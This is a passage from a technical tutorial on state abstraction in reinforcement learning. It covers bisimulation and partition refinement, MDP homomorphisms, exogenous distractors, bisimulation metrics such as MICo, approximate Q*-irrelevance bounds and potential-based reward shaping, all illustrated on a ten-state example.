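| Split by next block | {A-red, A-green}, {B}, {B′}, {C}, {C′}, {D}, {E}, {F}, {End} | 9 |
| Check again | No change | 9 |

B, B′, F and End begin in the same block because both actions give a reward of 0 in all four. Going left leads from B to C, from B′ to C′, from F to A-red, and from End back to End. These destinations are in four different blocks, so the four states end up in separate blocks. A-red and A-green give the same rewards, and both actions in each lead to End, so they stay in the same block. The coarsest bisimulation therefore has nine classes, and the only detail it discards is the colour of the lamp.

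The procedure never separates two bisimilar states. At the start, each class of the coarsest bisimulation lies within a single block. As long as this holds, every block is a union of these classes, so bisimilar states have equal probabilities of reaching each block and stay together in the next round. When the splitting stops, the blocks satisfy the definition of a bisimulation, and it must be the coarsest one because no bisimilar states were separated.

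Longer tasks can need more rounds. In a corridor where only the last cell gives a reward, grouping by reward isolates that cell. Each later round separates the next cell back, until every cell has its own class. This happens because each cell is a different number of steps from the reward.

Ferns and colleagues give the running time of Givan, Dean and Greig's procedure as $O(|A||S|^3)$, for $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states. This is far less work than trying every partition, but it still requires a full table of rewards and transition probabilities. Dean and Givan designed their version to work on feature-based descriptions of an MDP, so that it never has to list every state. Requiring exact equivalence also makes the computation easier. Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, give a polynomial-time test of whether two MDPs are equivalent, but prove that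 finding the smallest MDP equivalent to a given one within a tolerance is NP-hard.

### What the coarsest bisimulation keeps

Keeping every state separate is always a bisimulation, so an encoder can compute a bisimulation without ignoring the lamp. To ignore the lamp, it must compute a bisimulation coarse enough to merge A-red with A-green, such as the coarsest one.

Definitions of bisimulation differ slightly. Ferns and colleagues use "if and only if", so states that satisfy the two equations have to merge. Under their definition, keeping A-red and A-green apart would not count as a bisimulation. The coarsest bisimulation is the same under both definitions.

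Suppose every reward in the ten-state example is 0. Grouping by reward produces a single block, and no action leads out of it, so partition refinement stops with all ten states merged. Any other constant reward has the same effect, provided End gives it too. The abstraction discards the delay before the task ends, the number of steps between states and the layout of the transitions.

In the vending machine, two states can differ because a button works in one and not in the other. If every action is available in every state of an MDP, states can differ at first only in their rewards. The transition probabilities then determine which other states become separated as a result. If we restore only E's reward of 3 for going left, E separates from the rest, and then F does because going right from it leads to E. The other eight states remain merged.

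Ferns and colleagues give a similar example with four states and one action. States $s$ and $t$ each lead to $v$ with some probability, and $u$ never does. If no state gives a reward, all four are bisimilar. If $v$ gives any reward, it is no longer bisimilar to the other three, and $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar only if they are equally likely to lead to $v$.

The collapse is a problem for an agent that must learn its abstraction from experience. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, observe that when rewards are rare, the agent may merge every state until it happens to find a reward. Until then, the abstraction doesn't help the agent explore, which is when it needs that help most.

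Once there are rewards, the coarsest bisimulation can keep more detail than an optimal agent needs. It still separates A-red from B because of the delay, and B from B′ because of a mistake an optimal agent never makes. Castro calls this strictness "pessimism" because bisimilar states must match under every action, including very bad ones.

Castro addresses this by comparing states under a single policy $\pi$. States are $\pi$-bisimilar if they have the same average reward under $\pi$ and the same probability of moving to each class. Suppose the agent goes right in F and left everywhere else, which is optimal. C and C′ now merge, so B and B′ do too. D joins A-red and A-green, because the policy never uses the action that distinguishes them. Six classes remain: {A-red, A-green, D}, {B, B′}, {C, C′}, {E}, {F} and {End}. A-red and B stay separate, although $Q^*$-irrelevance would merge them,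 and A-red and D share a class, which $Q^*$-irrelevance forbids. So this condition is neither stricter nor looser than $Q^*$-irrelevance, and its classes can change with the policy.

### Matching actions with different names

Bisimulation also misses some symmetries. Suppose we add a state M to the example in which going right gives a reward of 1, going left gives 0, and both end the task. M is A-red with the two actions swapped, so an agent that knows how to act in one state only needs to reverse its choice in the other. But bisimulation compares left with left and right with right, so it separates the two states. The other four conditions from the previous section also separate them, even $\pi^*$-irrelevance, because the best action is right in M and left in A-red.

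Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, handles such cases with MDP homomorphisms. A homomorphism has a function $f$ that maps states to the states of a smaller MDP and, for each state $s$, a function $g_s$ that maps its actions to actions there. The smaller MDP must satisfy

$$r'(f(s), g_s(a)) = r(s,a), \qquad p'(f(t) \mid f(s), g_s(a)) = \sum_{u:\, f(u)=f(t)} p(u \mid s,a).$$

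These are the bisimulation conditions with a translation of actions added. For M, the translation swaps left and right. The agent still has to know whether left and right are swapped in its current state, so the distinction between M and A-red moves from the state abstraction into $g_s$.

Ravindran illustrates the idea with a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal through the goal. Going east from a cell has the same effect, after reflection, as going north from its mirror image. The two cells can be merged, and a solution for half the grid gives a solution for all of it.

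A four-state example shows how the merging spreads. In state $s_2$, action $a_1$ gives a reward of 0.8 and leads to $s_4$ with probability 0.8 and to $s_1$ with probability 0.2. Action $a_2$ gives 0.2 and has the two probabilities reversed. State $s_3$ is the same with the actions swapped. Dean and Givan's method can't reduce this MDP, but a homomorphism merges $s_2$ with $s_3$. From $s_1$, one action usually leads to $s_2$ and the other to $s_3$. After the merger, both always lead to the same state, so they become one action. The two actions in the end state $s_4$ also become one, and the eight state-action pairs shrink to four. Ravindran finds such reductions by applying partition refinement to state-action pairs instead of states.

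An optimal policy for the smaller MDP translates back into an optimal policy for the original. If several actions in a state translate to the same action, the agent can divide that action's probability equally among them. The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ equals the optimal value of the translated action in the translated state.

If actions keep their names, homomorphisms merge no more states than bisimulation does. Ravindran proves that, in this case, two MDPs are bisimilar exactly when some third MDP is a homomorphic image of both. If actions can be relabelled, the correspondence still holds as long as bisimulation also compares state-action pairs. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) restates the link in both directions, including that a homomorphism exists between any two MDPs related by a maximal bisimulation. Taylor's *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* defines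 a distance between states that is zero exactly when homomorphisms merge them.

Relabelling doesn't remove the pessimism Castro describes. Every action in one state still needs a counterpart in the other, and C has no action that gives 0 to match going right in C′. Homomorphisms therefore don't merge B and B′ either.

### Noise that evolves on its own

Changing the wallpaper in a kitchen doesn't affect a dish-washing robot's task. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) explains that a bisimulation for this task could compare only where the dishes are and how dirty they are. Many distractions, unlike wallpaper, change over time. Efroni and colleagues describe an agent walking beside a pond, whose camera also records ducks, swaying trees and changing light. The ducks' positions in one frame help predict their positions in the next, so the agent can't treat them as independent random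 noise. A method that predicts the whole image will use resources to model the ducks.

Efroni and colleagues formalise this situation as an exogenous block MDP. The agent sees an observation $x$, such as a camera image, that a hidden state produces. No observation can come from two different hidden states, so the image contains enough information to identify the hidden state. That state has two parts, a task state $s$ and noise $\xi$, which evolve separately:

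$$p(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = p(s' \mid s,a)\, p(\xi' \mid \xi)$$

The agent's action affects the task state but not the noise, and the noise doesn't affect the task state. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) explicitly states the further condition that the reward depends only on the task state and action.

Under these conditions, grouping observations by task state gives a bisimulation. Two observations with the same $s$ have the same reward for every action. They also have the same probability of leading to an observation with task state $s'$, because summing over all possible noise leaves $p(s' \mid s,a)$. The noise may have any number of states and any dynamics of its own. Ten independent background lights that are each on or off multiply the number of hidden states by 1,024, but the coarsest bisimulation still has at most one class per task state.

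Luo and colleagues prove the same result using distances. They start with a distance of zero between every pair of observations and repeatedly update it from differences in rewards and transitions. Observations that differ only in noise stay at distance zero after every update. For Castro's policy-specific version, the proof also requires a policy that ignores the noise, unlike the earlier policy, which responded to the lamp.

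The condition on rewards matters because a feature can be outside the agent's control and still affect its reward. *Learning Compact Models for Planning with Exogenous Processes* (2019) describes earlier work in which the total reward is the sum of one part from the task state and another from the exogenous state. An optimal policy can ignore the exogenous part because no action changes it, but bisimulation still separates states whose rewards differ because of it. If a green lamp added 0.3 to the reward for either action, going left would still be best in both A-red and A-green, but the two states would no longer be bisimilar, and their $Q^*$ values would differ too.

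Luo and colleagues' definition of "perfect denoising" requires an encoder to give the same output for observations that differ only in noise, and different outputs for observations with different task states. The proof establishes only the first requirement. The second can fail, as in the constant-reward case, where the coarsest bisimulation merges all the task states along with the noise.

Efroni and colleagues avoid this collapse by learning without rewards. Their algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination, builds a list of action sequences one step at a time. At each step it trains a classifier to predict which sequence led to a given observation. If the classifier can't distinguish two sequences, the algorithm treats them as reaching the same task state and drops one. The ducks don't help the classifier because they move the same way whatever the agent does. Efroni and colleagues prove that,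 when the task dynamics are nearly deterministic, the number of samples needed depends on the number of task states and not directly on the number of noise states.

Predictive Path Elimination removes what the agent can't influence, whereas the coarsest bisimulation removes what doesn't affect reward. If the agent could switch the lamp between red and green, Predictive Path Elimination would keep the colour in the task state, but the coarsest bisimulation would still discard it as long as the colour never affected a reward.

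## Bisimulation metrics and the cost of merging states that are only similar

Bisimulation does not tolerate small differences. Suppose we add states J and K to the ten-state example. In both, every action gives a reward of 0 and leads either to E or to the end of the task. The agent reaches E with probability 0.5 from J and 0.51 from K. J is worth 0.75 and K is worth 0.765, but no bisimulation can merge them. The 0.01 difference in probability also prevents merging any two states that differ only in whether they lead to J or K. If both probabilities were 0.5, J and K would be bisimilar, and so would each of those pairs.

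Ferns and colleagues point out that the probabilities in a model usually come from experiments or estimates. Suppose an agent tries an action 100 times in each of two identical states, and each try leads to E with probability 0.5. The two counts of E will match only about 6% of the time, so the states will usually differ in the agent's estimated model.

Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no condition with a bisimulation metric, a distance between states that is zero exactly when they are bisimilar. They also required the distance to vary smoothly with the rewards and transition probabilities, because a distance of 0 for bisimilar states and 1 for all others would meet the first requirement without improving on the yes-or-no condition.

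### A distance built from rewards and transitions

The distance between two states compares them action by action and takes the largest result:

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big( |r(s,a) - r(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a),\, p(\cdot \mid t,a)\big) \Big)$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second compares the action's distributions over next states, using the Wasserstein distance $W_d$, also known as the Kantorovich distance. We can picture a probability distribution as heaps of sand on the states, with a total weight of 1. To turn one distribution into another, we carry sand between states and multiply the weight of each load by the distance $d$ it travels. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible sum of these products.

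For J and K, the optimal transport plan leaves most of the probability in place and moves 0.01 from End to E. These two states are 3 apart, because going left gives a reward of 3 in E and 0 in End. The transport distance is therefore 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, and discounting gives $d(J,K) = 0.015$. The values of J and K also differ by 0.015.

Ferns and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and give the two terms weights that sum to at most 1. They suggest weights of $1-\gamma$ for rewards and $\gamma$ for transitions. Castro leaves out the scaling, as does the equation above. With the suggested weights, the scaling divides every distance by the same constant.

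They also tried a metric that measures how much probability has to move between bisimulation classes but ignores how far. It therefore treats moving probability from A-red to D the same as moving it from A-red to E. On a 5-by-5 grid, this metric was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute than the Wasserstein metric. But at a discount factor of 0.9, it went abruptly from merging no states to merging all of them as the tolerance for merging increased. The Wasserstein metric behaved quite differently at that discount factor.

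### Repeating the update

The definition is circular because $W_d$ depends on the distances we want to find. We can set every distance to 0, compute the right-hand side for each pair of states, and repeat with the new distances. The first update gives the largest difference in immediate rewards. The second adds discounted reward differences one step later, and so on. After $n$ updates, the pairs still at distance 0 are those that share a block after $n$ rounds of partition refinement.

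This process converges because each update brings any two candidate distances closer together. If two candidates differ by at most $\delta$ on every pair of states, then the expected distance under any transport plan also differs by at most $\delta$ between them. The reward terms are the same for both, so the updated distances differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. Since $\gamma < 1$, repeated updates shrink the difference toward zero. An update leaves a solution unchanged, so there is exactly one solution, and the process converges to it from any starting point.

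If rewards differ by at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no distance exceeds 10. After 66 updates starting from 0, every distance is within 0.01 of the solution.

Ferns and colleagues (2004) proved only that a smallest solution exists and that it is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar. In *MICo*, Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) credit the contraction argument to a 2011 paper by Ferns, Panangaden and Precup.

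The argument fails without discounting. Suppose two states each lead only to themselves and always give a reward of 0. At $\gamma = 1$ the equation becomes $d(s,t) = d(s,t)$, which any number satisfies. Zurek and colleagues avoid this by defining the distance as the value of a two-player game. That value is unique even at $\gamma = 1$, although it can be infinite.

### What the distance says about value

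Bisimulation distance limits how much optimal values can differ:

$$|V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le d(s,t)$$

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. Suppose the bound holds for the states the agent can reach next. Moving probability from one next state to another then changes the expected value by at most the amount moved times the distance between the two states. The minimum transport cost is therefore at least the difference in expected next value. Adding the reward difference shows that each action's value differs between $s$ and $t$ by at most $d(s,t)$, so the value of the best action does too. The same argument shows that $|Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(t,a)| \le d(s,t)$ for every action.

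The bound does not hold for every policy, because a policy that depends on the lamp can give A-red and A-green different values even though the distance between them is 0.

All transitions in the original ten-state example are deterministic, so the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the two next states. Two updates give the exact distances because every path reaches End within two steps.

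| Pair | Largest difference in $Q^*$ | Distance after one update | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-red and A-green | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A-red and D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B and B′ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A-red and B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A-red and E | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For A-red and B, going left gives a reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other, a difference of 1. It leads from A-red to End and from B to C. End and C are 2 apart, so the next step adds $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. For A-red and E, the immediate rewards differ by 2 and both states lead to End.

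A-red is therefore as far from B, which has identical optimal action values, as from E, whose value is three times as high. A-red and B have equal values because A-red gives 1 more immediately and B gives 2 more one step later, which is worth 1 after discounting. These differences cancel when the values are subtracted, but the metric adds the absolute difference at each step, so it only sets an upper limit on the difference in value.

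The bisimulation distance between two states can exceed the difference in their optimal values by any amount. Castro gives an example with a discount factor of 0.9 in which two states have the same optimal value, $10K$, but are $10K$ apart, for any reward $K$. The best action has a different name in each state.

Zurek and colleagues' game makes both problems easier to see. The game starts from a pair of states. A challenger picks one state and an action to take there. A matcher picks an action in the other state and decides how to pair the random outcomes of the two actions. The challenger collects the absolute difference in reward, and play moves to the next pair. If the matcher must copy the challenger's action, the value of the game is the original metric.

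If the matcher can choose any action, the value is Taylor, Precup and Panangaden's lax bisimulation metric, the distance associated with homomorphisms. Castro's two states are at distance 0 under this metric. A-red and B are still 1 apart, because when the challenger goes left in A-red, the matcher can limit the loss to 1 by going right in B but can't remove it. A-red and E stay 2 apart.

### Following a single policy

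The original metric is slow to compute. According to Castro and colleagues, each update solves a transport problem for every pair of states and every action, and each problem takes about $|S|^3$ steps in practice. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, one update takes on the order of $10^{16}$ steps.

*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) treats calculating a bisimulation metric as planning against an adversary that chooses the transition probabilities. Policy iteration fixes a strategy, calculates its exact value against the adversary, and then improves the strategy. Pérez proves that this takes polynomial time for a fixed discount factor, and in experiments it was more efficient than repeatedly updating the metric.

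Castro's on-policy metric reduces the work by following one policy $\pi$. It uses the average reward $r_\pi(s)$ and the average transition probabilities $P^\pi_s$ under that policy:

$$d^\pi(s,t) = |r_\pi(s) - r_\pi(t)| + \gamma\, W_{d^\pi}(P^\pi_s, P^\pi_t)$$

Each pair of states now requires one transport problem instead of one per action, which reduces the computation by a factor of $|A|$. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, each state has one successor, so there is no transport problem to solve. Castro uses this simplification to learn distances from sampled transitions. In the version for the original metric, the agent takes the same action from two states and raises its estimate of their distance if the sample implies a larger one. The estimates converge to the exact distances as long as every combination of two states and an action continues to be sampled.

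The on-policy metric bounds differences in $V^\pi$ instead of $V^*$. It is zero exactly when two states are $\pi$-bisimilar, so under the earlier policy of going right in F and left everywhere else, A-red and D are at distance 0. A-red is still at distance 2 from both B and E, because the metric excludes differences in actions the policy doesn't take but still adds up differences that occur at separate times.

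Random transitions bring the transport problem back. Castro and colleagues avoid it with MICo, short for "matching under independent couplings". Instead of finding the cheapest way to pair up the next states, MICo draws them independently and averages their distances:

$$U^\pi(s,t) = |r_\pi(s) - r_\pi(t)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P^\pi_s,\; t' \sim P^\pi_t}\big[U^\pi(s',t')\big]$$

In the 1,000-state example, MICo reduces an update from about $10^{15}$ steps for the on-policy metric to $10^{12}$. It also satisfies $|V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(t)| \le U^\pi(s,t)$.

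MICo is also easier to learn from experience. Computing the Wasserstein distance in the bisimulation metric requires the full transition distributions, and estimates of it from samples are generally biased. MICo needs only the average distance between independently drawn next states, which can be estimated from one sampled transition from each state. If the transitions from $s$ and $t$ give rewards $r$ and $\tilde r$ and lead to $s'$ and $t'$, the agent moves its estimate of $U(s,t)$ part of the way towards $|r - \tilde r| + \gamma U(s',t')$. This is ordinary value learning in an MDP whose states are pairs of the original states and whose reward is the absolute difference between the rewards of the two states in the pair. Castro and colleagues prove that the estimates converge if rewards depend only on the state.

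### When a distractor has a positive distance

The lamp in the ten-state example is a distractor, a varying feature that affects neither the reward nor anything that leads to reward. The original metric always puts A-red and A-green at distance 0, but the on-policy metric does so only if the policy does not depend on the lamp. If the policy is to go left when the lamp is red and right when it is green, the on-policy distance between the two states is 1.

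An agent in training may well have a policy like this, because its network can respond to the lamp before it has learned to ignore the colour. If the encoder is being trained at the same time to match the on-policy distance, that objective favours keeping the colour.

MICo depends on the policy in the same way, and because it draws next states independently, it can also give a positive distance to states that behave identically under that policy. Suppose J has two versions, J-red and J-green, that differ only in the lamp's colour, and the agent always goes left. The on-policy metric gives them distance 0, because the optimal transport plan pairs E with E and End with End. With independent draws, one state leads to E and the other to End half the time, and E and End are 3 apart, so the MICo distance is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 3 = 0.75$.

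J-red is also 0.75 away from itself and from End. Two states that differ only in the lamp's colour are therefore as far apart as a state with a chance to collect 3 and the end of the task.

Randomness makes a state's distance from itself positive only if it leads to states with different expected rewards. If the lamp changed colour at random but the expected rewards stayed the same, the distance would still be 0. Castro and colleagues are therefore slightly too strict in writing that a state has zero distance from itself exactly when its future under the policy is deterministic.

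Networks are trained with a reduced distance, which subtracts half of each state's self-distance from the distance between the two states. This brings the distance between J-red and J-green back to 0, but it puts J-red only $0.75 - 0.375 = 0.375$ from End, although their values differ by 0.75. The reduced distance is therefore no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the difference in value. In tests on randomly generated MDPs, it still exceeded that difference on average.

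*A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* partly restores the guarantee. For rewards between −1 and 1, it proves that

$$|V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(t)| \le \Pi U^\pi(s,t) + \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\Pi U^\pi$ is the reduced distance, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of the expected reward across possible next states. The extra term disappears when the expected reward is the same in all of those states.

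The same paper addresses whether an encoder could reproduce these distances. Many finite metrics can't be represented exactly by points in Euclidean space of any dimension, but the reduced MICo distance can be written as the squared Euclidean distance between vectors with at most one dimension per state. The number of dimensions needed for an approximate representation grows only with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states.

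### A revised reward term

Averaging rewards over a policy can also hide differences that matter for choosing actions. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. In each state, the policy is equally likely to take an action with reward 0 or one with reward 1, but the rewarding action is $a_1$ in one state and $a_2$ in the other. Both states have the same average reward and lead to the same place, so the on-policy metric puts them at distance 0 even though their best actions differ.

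Their revision draws an action independently in each state and averages the absolute difference in reward. The distance in the example becomes $2/((2-\gamma)(4-\gamma))$, or about 0.59 at a discount factor of 0.9. They prove that the revised update still converges to a unique solution and that its distances bound differences in both $V^\pi$ and $Q^\pi$.

The revision can also assign a positive distance to states that behave identically. If the agent flips a coin to choose its action in A-red and A-green, it collects 1 half the time and 0 half the time in each. Two independently drawn rewards differ by 1 half the time, so the two states are 0.5 apart, and A-red is also 0.5 away from itself. Both the on-policy metric and MICo give these pairs a distance of 0. The revision makes the distance more sensitive to differences between actions, but when the policy is random, it can also place observations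 that differ only in a distractor further apart.

Zhang and colleagues weight immediate rewards by $1-c$ and next states by $c$, and they also let training adjust $c$. They prove convergence if $c$ approaches a fixed value or changes only slightly from step to step. Ferns and colleagues prove that their distance limits differences in value, but their proof requires the weight on next states to be at least $\gamma$. If training lowered $c$ below $\gamma$, a proof of that kind would no longer apply.

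### Comparing states in different MDPs

A robot trained in a simulator has to act in a real environment with slightly different rewards and transition probabilities. In *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) extend the original metric to this case. They take $s$ from one MDP and $t$ from another with the same actions, and use each state's own rewards and transitions in the equation.

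Suppose a second copy of the ten-state example gives a reward of 3.1 instead of 3 for going left in E. The two versions of E are 0.1 apart, and the two versions of F are 0.05 apart because E is one step away. Every other state is at distance 0 from its copy. These distances equal the changes in optimal value.

Earlier work had compared states across MDPs but had not established which properties of a distance still hold in that setting. Tao and colleagues prove that the distance is the same in both directions and obeys a triangle inequality across three MDPs. They also bound the distance between a state and its counterpart in terms of the differences in rewards and transition probabilities.

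These results bound the value lost by using a policy from one MDP in another. If each state in the target MDP is within $\sigma$ of the source state whose action it copies, an optimal source policy loses at most $2\sigma/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1, the loss is at most 2. In tests on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, the actual loss always stayed within the bound. An earlier measure of the similarity between MDPs was sometimes below the actual loss.

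The generalised metric also tightens a bound on the error from merging states. Suppose each state takes on the rewards and transitions of a representative at most $\sigma$ away. Tao and colleagues prove that this changes optimal values by at most $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, half the previous bound. If B takes on the rewards and transitions of A-red, the error bound is $2/0.5 = 4$, but the actual error is 0 because both states are worth 1.

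### Merging states with similar action values

Approximate $Q^*$-irrelevance avoids this kind of overestimate by comparing action values directly. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, allow two states to merge if their optimal values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that an optimal policy for the smaller MDP loses at most

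$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

when the agent follows it in the original MDP.

The proof has three steps. Weighted averaging over a block changes an action's value by at most $\varepsilon$, and this error can recur at every later step, so the action values in the smaller MDP are within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones. The action that looks best in the smaller MDP may be overvalued by this much and the truly best action undervalued by as much, so a single choice can lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in value. The agent may make such a choice at every step, which multiplies the bound by a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

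Abel and colleagues also consider merging states with similar models. Merged states then have rewards within $\varepsilon$ of each other for every action, and probabilities of reaching each abstract state that are also within $\varepsilon$. The bound is much larger:

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,\big(1 + \gamma(|S|-1)\big)}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

In an example with 100 states and a discount factor of 0.9, the largest possible return is 10, so a bound of 10 or more guarantees nothing.

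| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Maximum loss, similar $Q^*$ | Maximum loss, similar models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 1,802 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 180.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0.002 | 1.802 |

At a tolerance of 0.01, merging by $Q^*$ guarantees a return of at least 8 when the optimal return is 10, while merging by models guarantees nothing. The model guarantee is weaker, even though exact model-irrelevance is the stricter condition, because the tolerance limits different quantities. Under $Q^*$ similarity, it directly limits the difference in long-run value. Under model similarity, it limits each one-step probability separately, and each action can have as many as 100 of them. Small errors in all of these probabilities can add up, and the states they lead to can differ in value by nearly 10. Abel and colleagues' proof allows merged states to differ in $Q^*$ by up to 9.01 in this example, and then applies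 the $Q^*$ bound to that difference.

The Wasserstein distance avoids the dependence on the number of states because it weights the probability moved by the distance between states, so moving probability between nearly equivalent states adds little to the total. Optimal action values differ by no more than the bisimulation distance, so states within $\varepsilon$ of each other have $Q^*$ values within $\varepsilon$. The smaller bound, $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, therefore applies to them too.

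Even the smaller bound can be far above the actual loss. Abel and colleagues tested merging states with similar $Q^*$ values in five environments with a discount factor of 0.95, where the largest possible return is 20. In a taxi task with 626 states, tolerances between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without lowering the return, although the bounds on the loss at those tolerances are 16 and 20. Above 0.025, the return dropped sharply. They attribute this to the task having a single goal, because an agent that loses information it needs to reach that goal can't collect any reward.

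In a random MDP with 100 states, exact merging left every state separate because no two had the same optimal action values. Raising the tolerance steadily reduced both the number of states and the return. Many policies in this environment were nearly optimal, so losing some information did less damage.

Approximate merging also has no unique coarsest abstraction. Suppose three states have optimal values of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 for their only action, and the tolerance is 0.01. The middle state can merge with either of the others, but the three can't all merge together. Abel and colleagues built their abstractions greedily and randomised the order of the states between trials, because a different order can produce different blocks. They also solved each MDP before merging, so these experiments measure how much information an agent can discard, not how much effort it saves.

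Two further conditions compare states by the relative sizes of their action values. Under one of them, A-red and E look identical because going left accounts for all of the total value in both states. But the bound also assumes that the totals are close. Here they are 1 and 3, which are far enough apart that the bound exceeds the largest possible return.

Merging by $Q^*$ can combine A-red with B at a tolerance of 0 and keep E separate until the tolerance reaches 2. With the bisimulation metric, merging A-red with B requires a tolerance of 2, which also allows A-red to be merged with E, and that merger misleads a planner in F.

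## How the discarded detail depends on the reward

All five conditions for merging states refer to the reward, either directly or through the values and best actions it produces. We can see how much the reward matters by changing only the rewards in the ten-state example and keeping its states, actions and transitions the same.

### Three changes of reward

The first change makes the reward depend on the lamp's colour. Left still gives a reward of 1 in A-red, but in A-green left now gives 0 and right gives 1. An agent that distinguishes the two states can get 1 in either. An agent that merged them and is equally likely to start in either gets 0.5 on average, whatever policy it follows. The merger satisfied model-irrelevance, the strictest condition, under the old reward, but it violates even $\pi^*$-irrelevance, the loosest, under the new one. Learning a new policy on the old abstract states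 doesn't help, because they don't record the colour.

The second change reverses the sign of every reward. Bisimulation compares rewards only for equality, so its nine classes stay the same, as do all the distances in the original bisimulation metric. But $Q^*$ now separates B′ from A-red, A-green and B. In C both actions give a reward of −2, so going left from B is worth −1. In C′ going right gives a reward of 0, so going left from B′ is worth 0. Going right in C′, which an optimal agent never did before the change, is now the best action there.

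For a fixed policy, reversing the rewards reverses the sign of $Q^\pi$, so two states that had equal values still do. Reversal can separate states with equal $Q^*$, because $Q^*$ is based on taking the best action at every later step, and the best action under the reversed reward may be the worst under the original. Keeping B′ merged with the other three would still not reduce the agent's return in this case, since going right is optimal in all four. But a single value for going left would no longer be correct for all of them.

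The third change leaves optimal behaviour alone. Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping, and a careless bonus can teach the agent to collect the bonus instead. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

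$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along any path, after discounting, the bonus for entering a state cancels the charge for leaving it one step later. Only the first charge remains, so the total return from $s$ changes by $-\Phi(s)$ whatever the agent does. Every action in $s$ loses the same amount of value, so the best action stays the best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant, no other change preserves the best policy in every environment.

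Suppose A-green has potential 1 and every other state has potential 0. Leaving A-green now reduces the reward by 1, so going left there gives a reward of 0 and going right gives −1. Left is still better by 1. But the optimal values are (0, −1) in A-green and (1, 0) in A-red, so the two states can't be merged under either $Q^*$-irrelevance or bisimulation.

| | Original | Lamp task | Reversed | Shaped |
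|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^*$ in A-red | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $Q^*$ in A-green | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| $Q^*$ in B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $Q^*$ in B′ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $Q^*$ in F | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| $Q^*$ in End | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Number of $Q^*$ classes | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
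| Number of bisimulation classes | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Shaping can even prevent all merging. If the nine states other than End have potentials of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, no two states have the same $Q^*$. If each state's potential is instead its own optimal value, every best action is worth 0 and every other action is worth minus the value lost by taking it. C can then merge with End, which leaves six classes. The $Q^*$ partition therefore depends on the reward function even when the optimal behaviour stays the same, and here it can have six classes or ten. Only $\pi^*$-irrelevance, which compares just the best actions, is unaffected by shaping.

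Behaviour during learning can be identical too. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares an agent that receives the shaped reward with one that receives the original reward but starts with each Q-value raised by the state's potential. Both make the same updates, and for a broad class of policies their actions are indistinguishable. With a learning rate of 1, for example, the first agent's estimate for going right in A-green drops from 0 to −1, and the second agent's drops from 1 to 0. After learning, the second agent has equal values for the two lamp colours and the first does not.

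It is possible to work backwards from $Q^*$ to the reward. If we know the transition probabilities, rearranging the Bellman equation gives

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Any change to an expected reward therefore changes $Q^*$ somewhere, although it may leave the partition unchanged, as doubling every reward does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that when the reward also depends on the next state, $Q^*$ determines everything about it except how it is spread over the possible next states. An optimal policy gives less information about the reward than $Q^*$ does. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), even a policy that uses every optimal action determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal.

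### Several rewards at once

If an agent has to handle several tasks in the same environment, an abstraction that preserves $Q^*$ for all of them must keep every distinction that any of the tasks needs. The coarsest such abstraction merges two states only if they have equal optimal values in every task.

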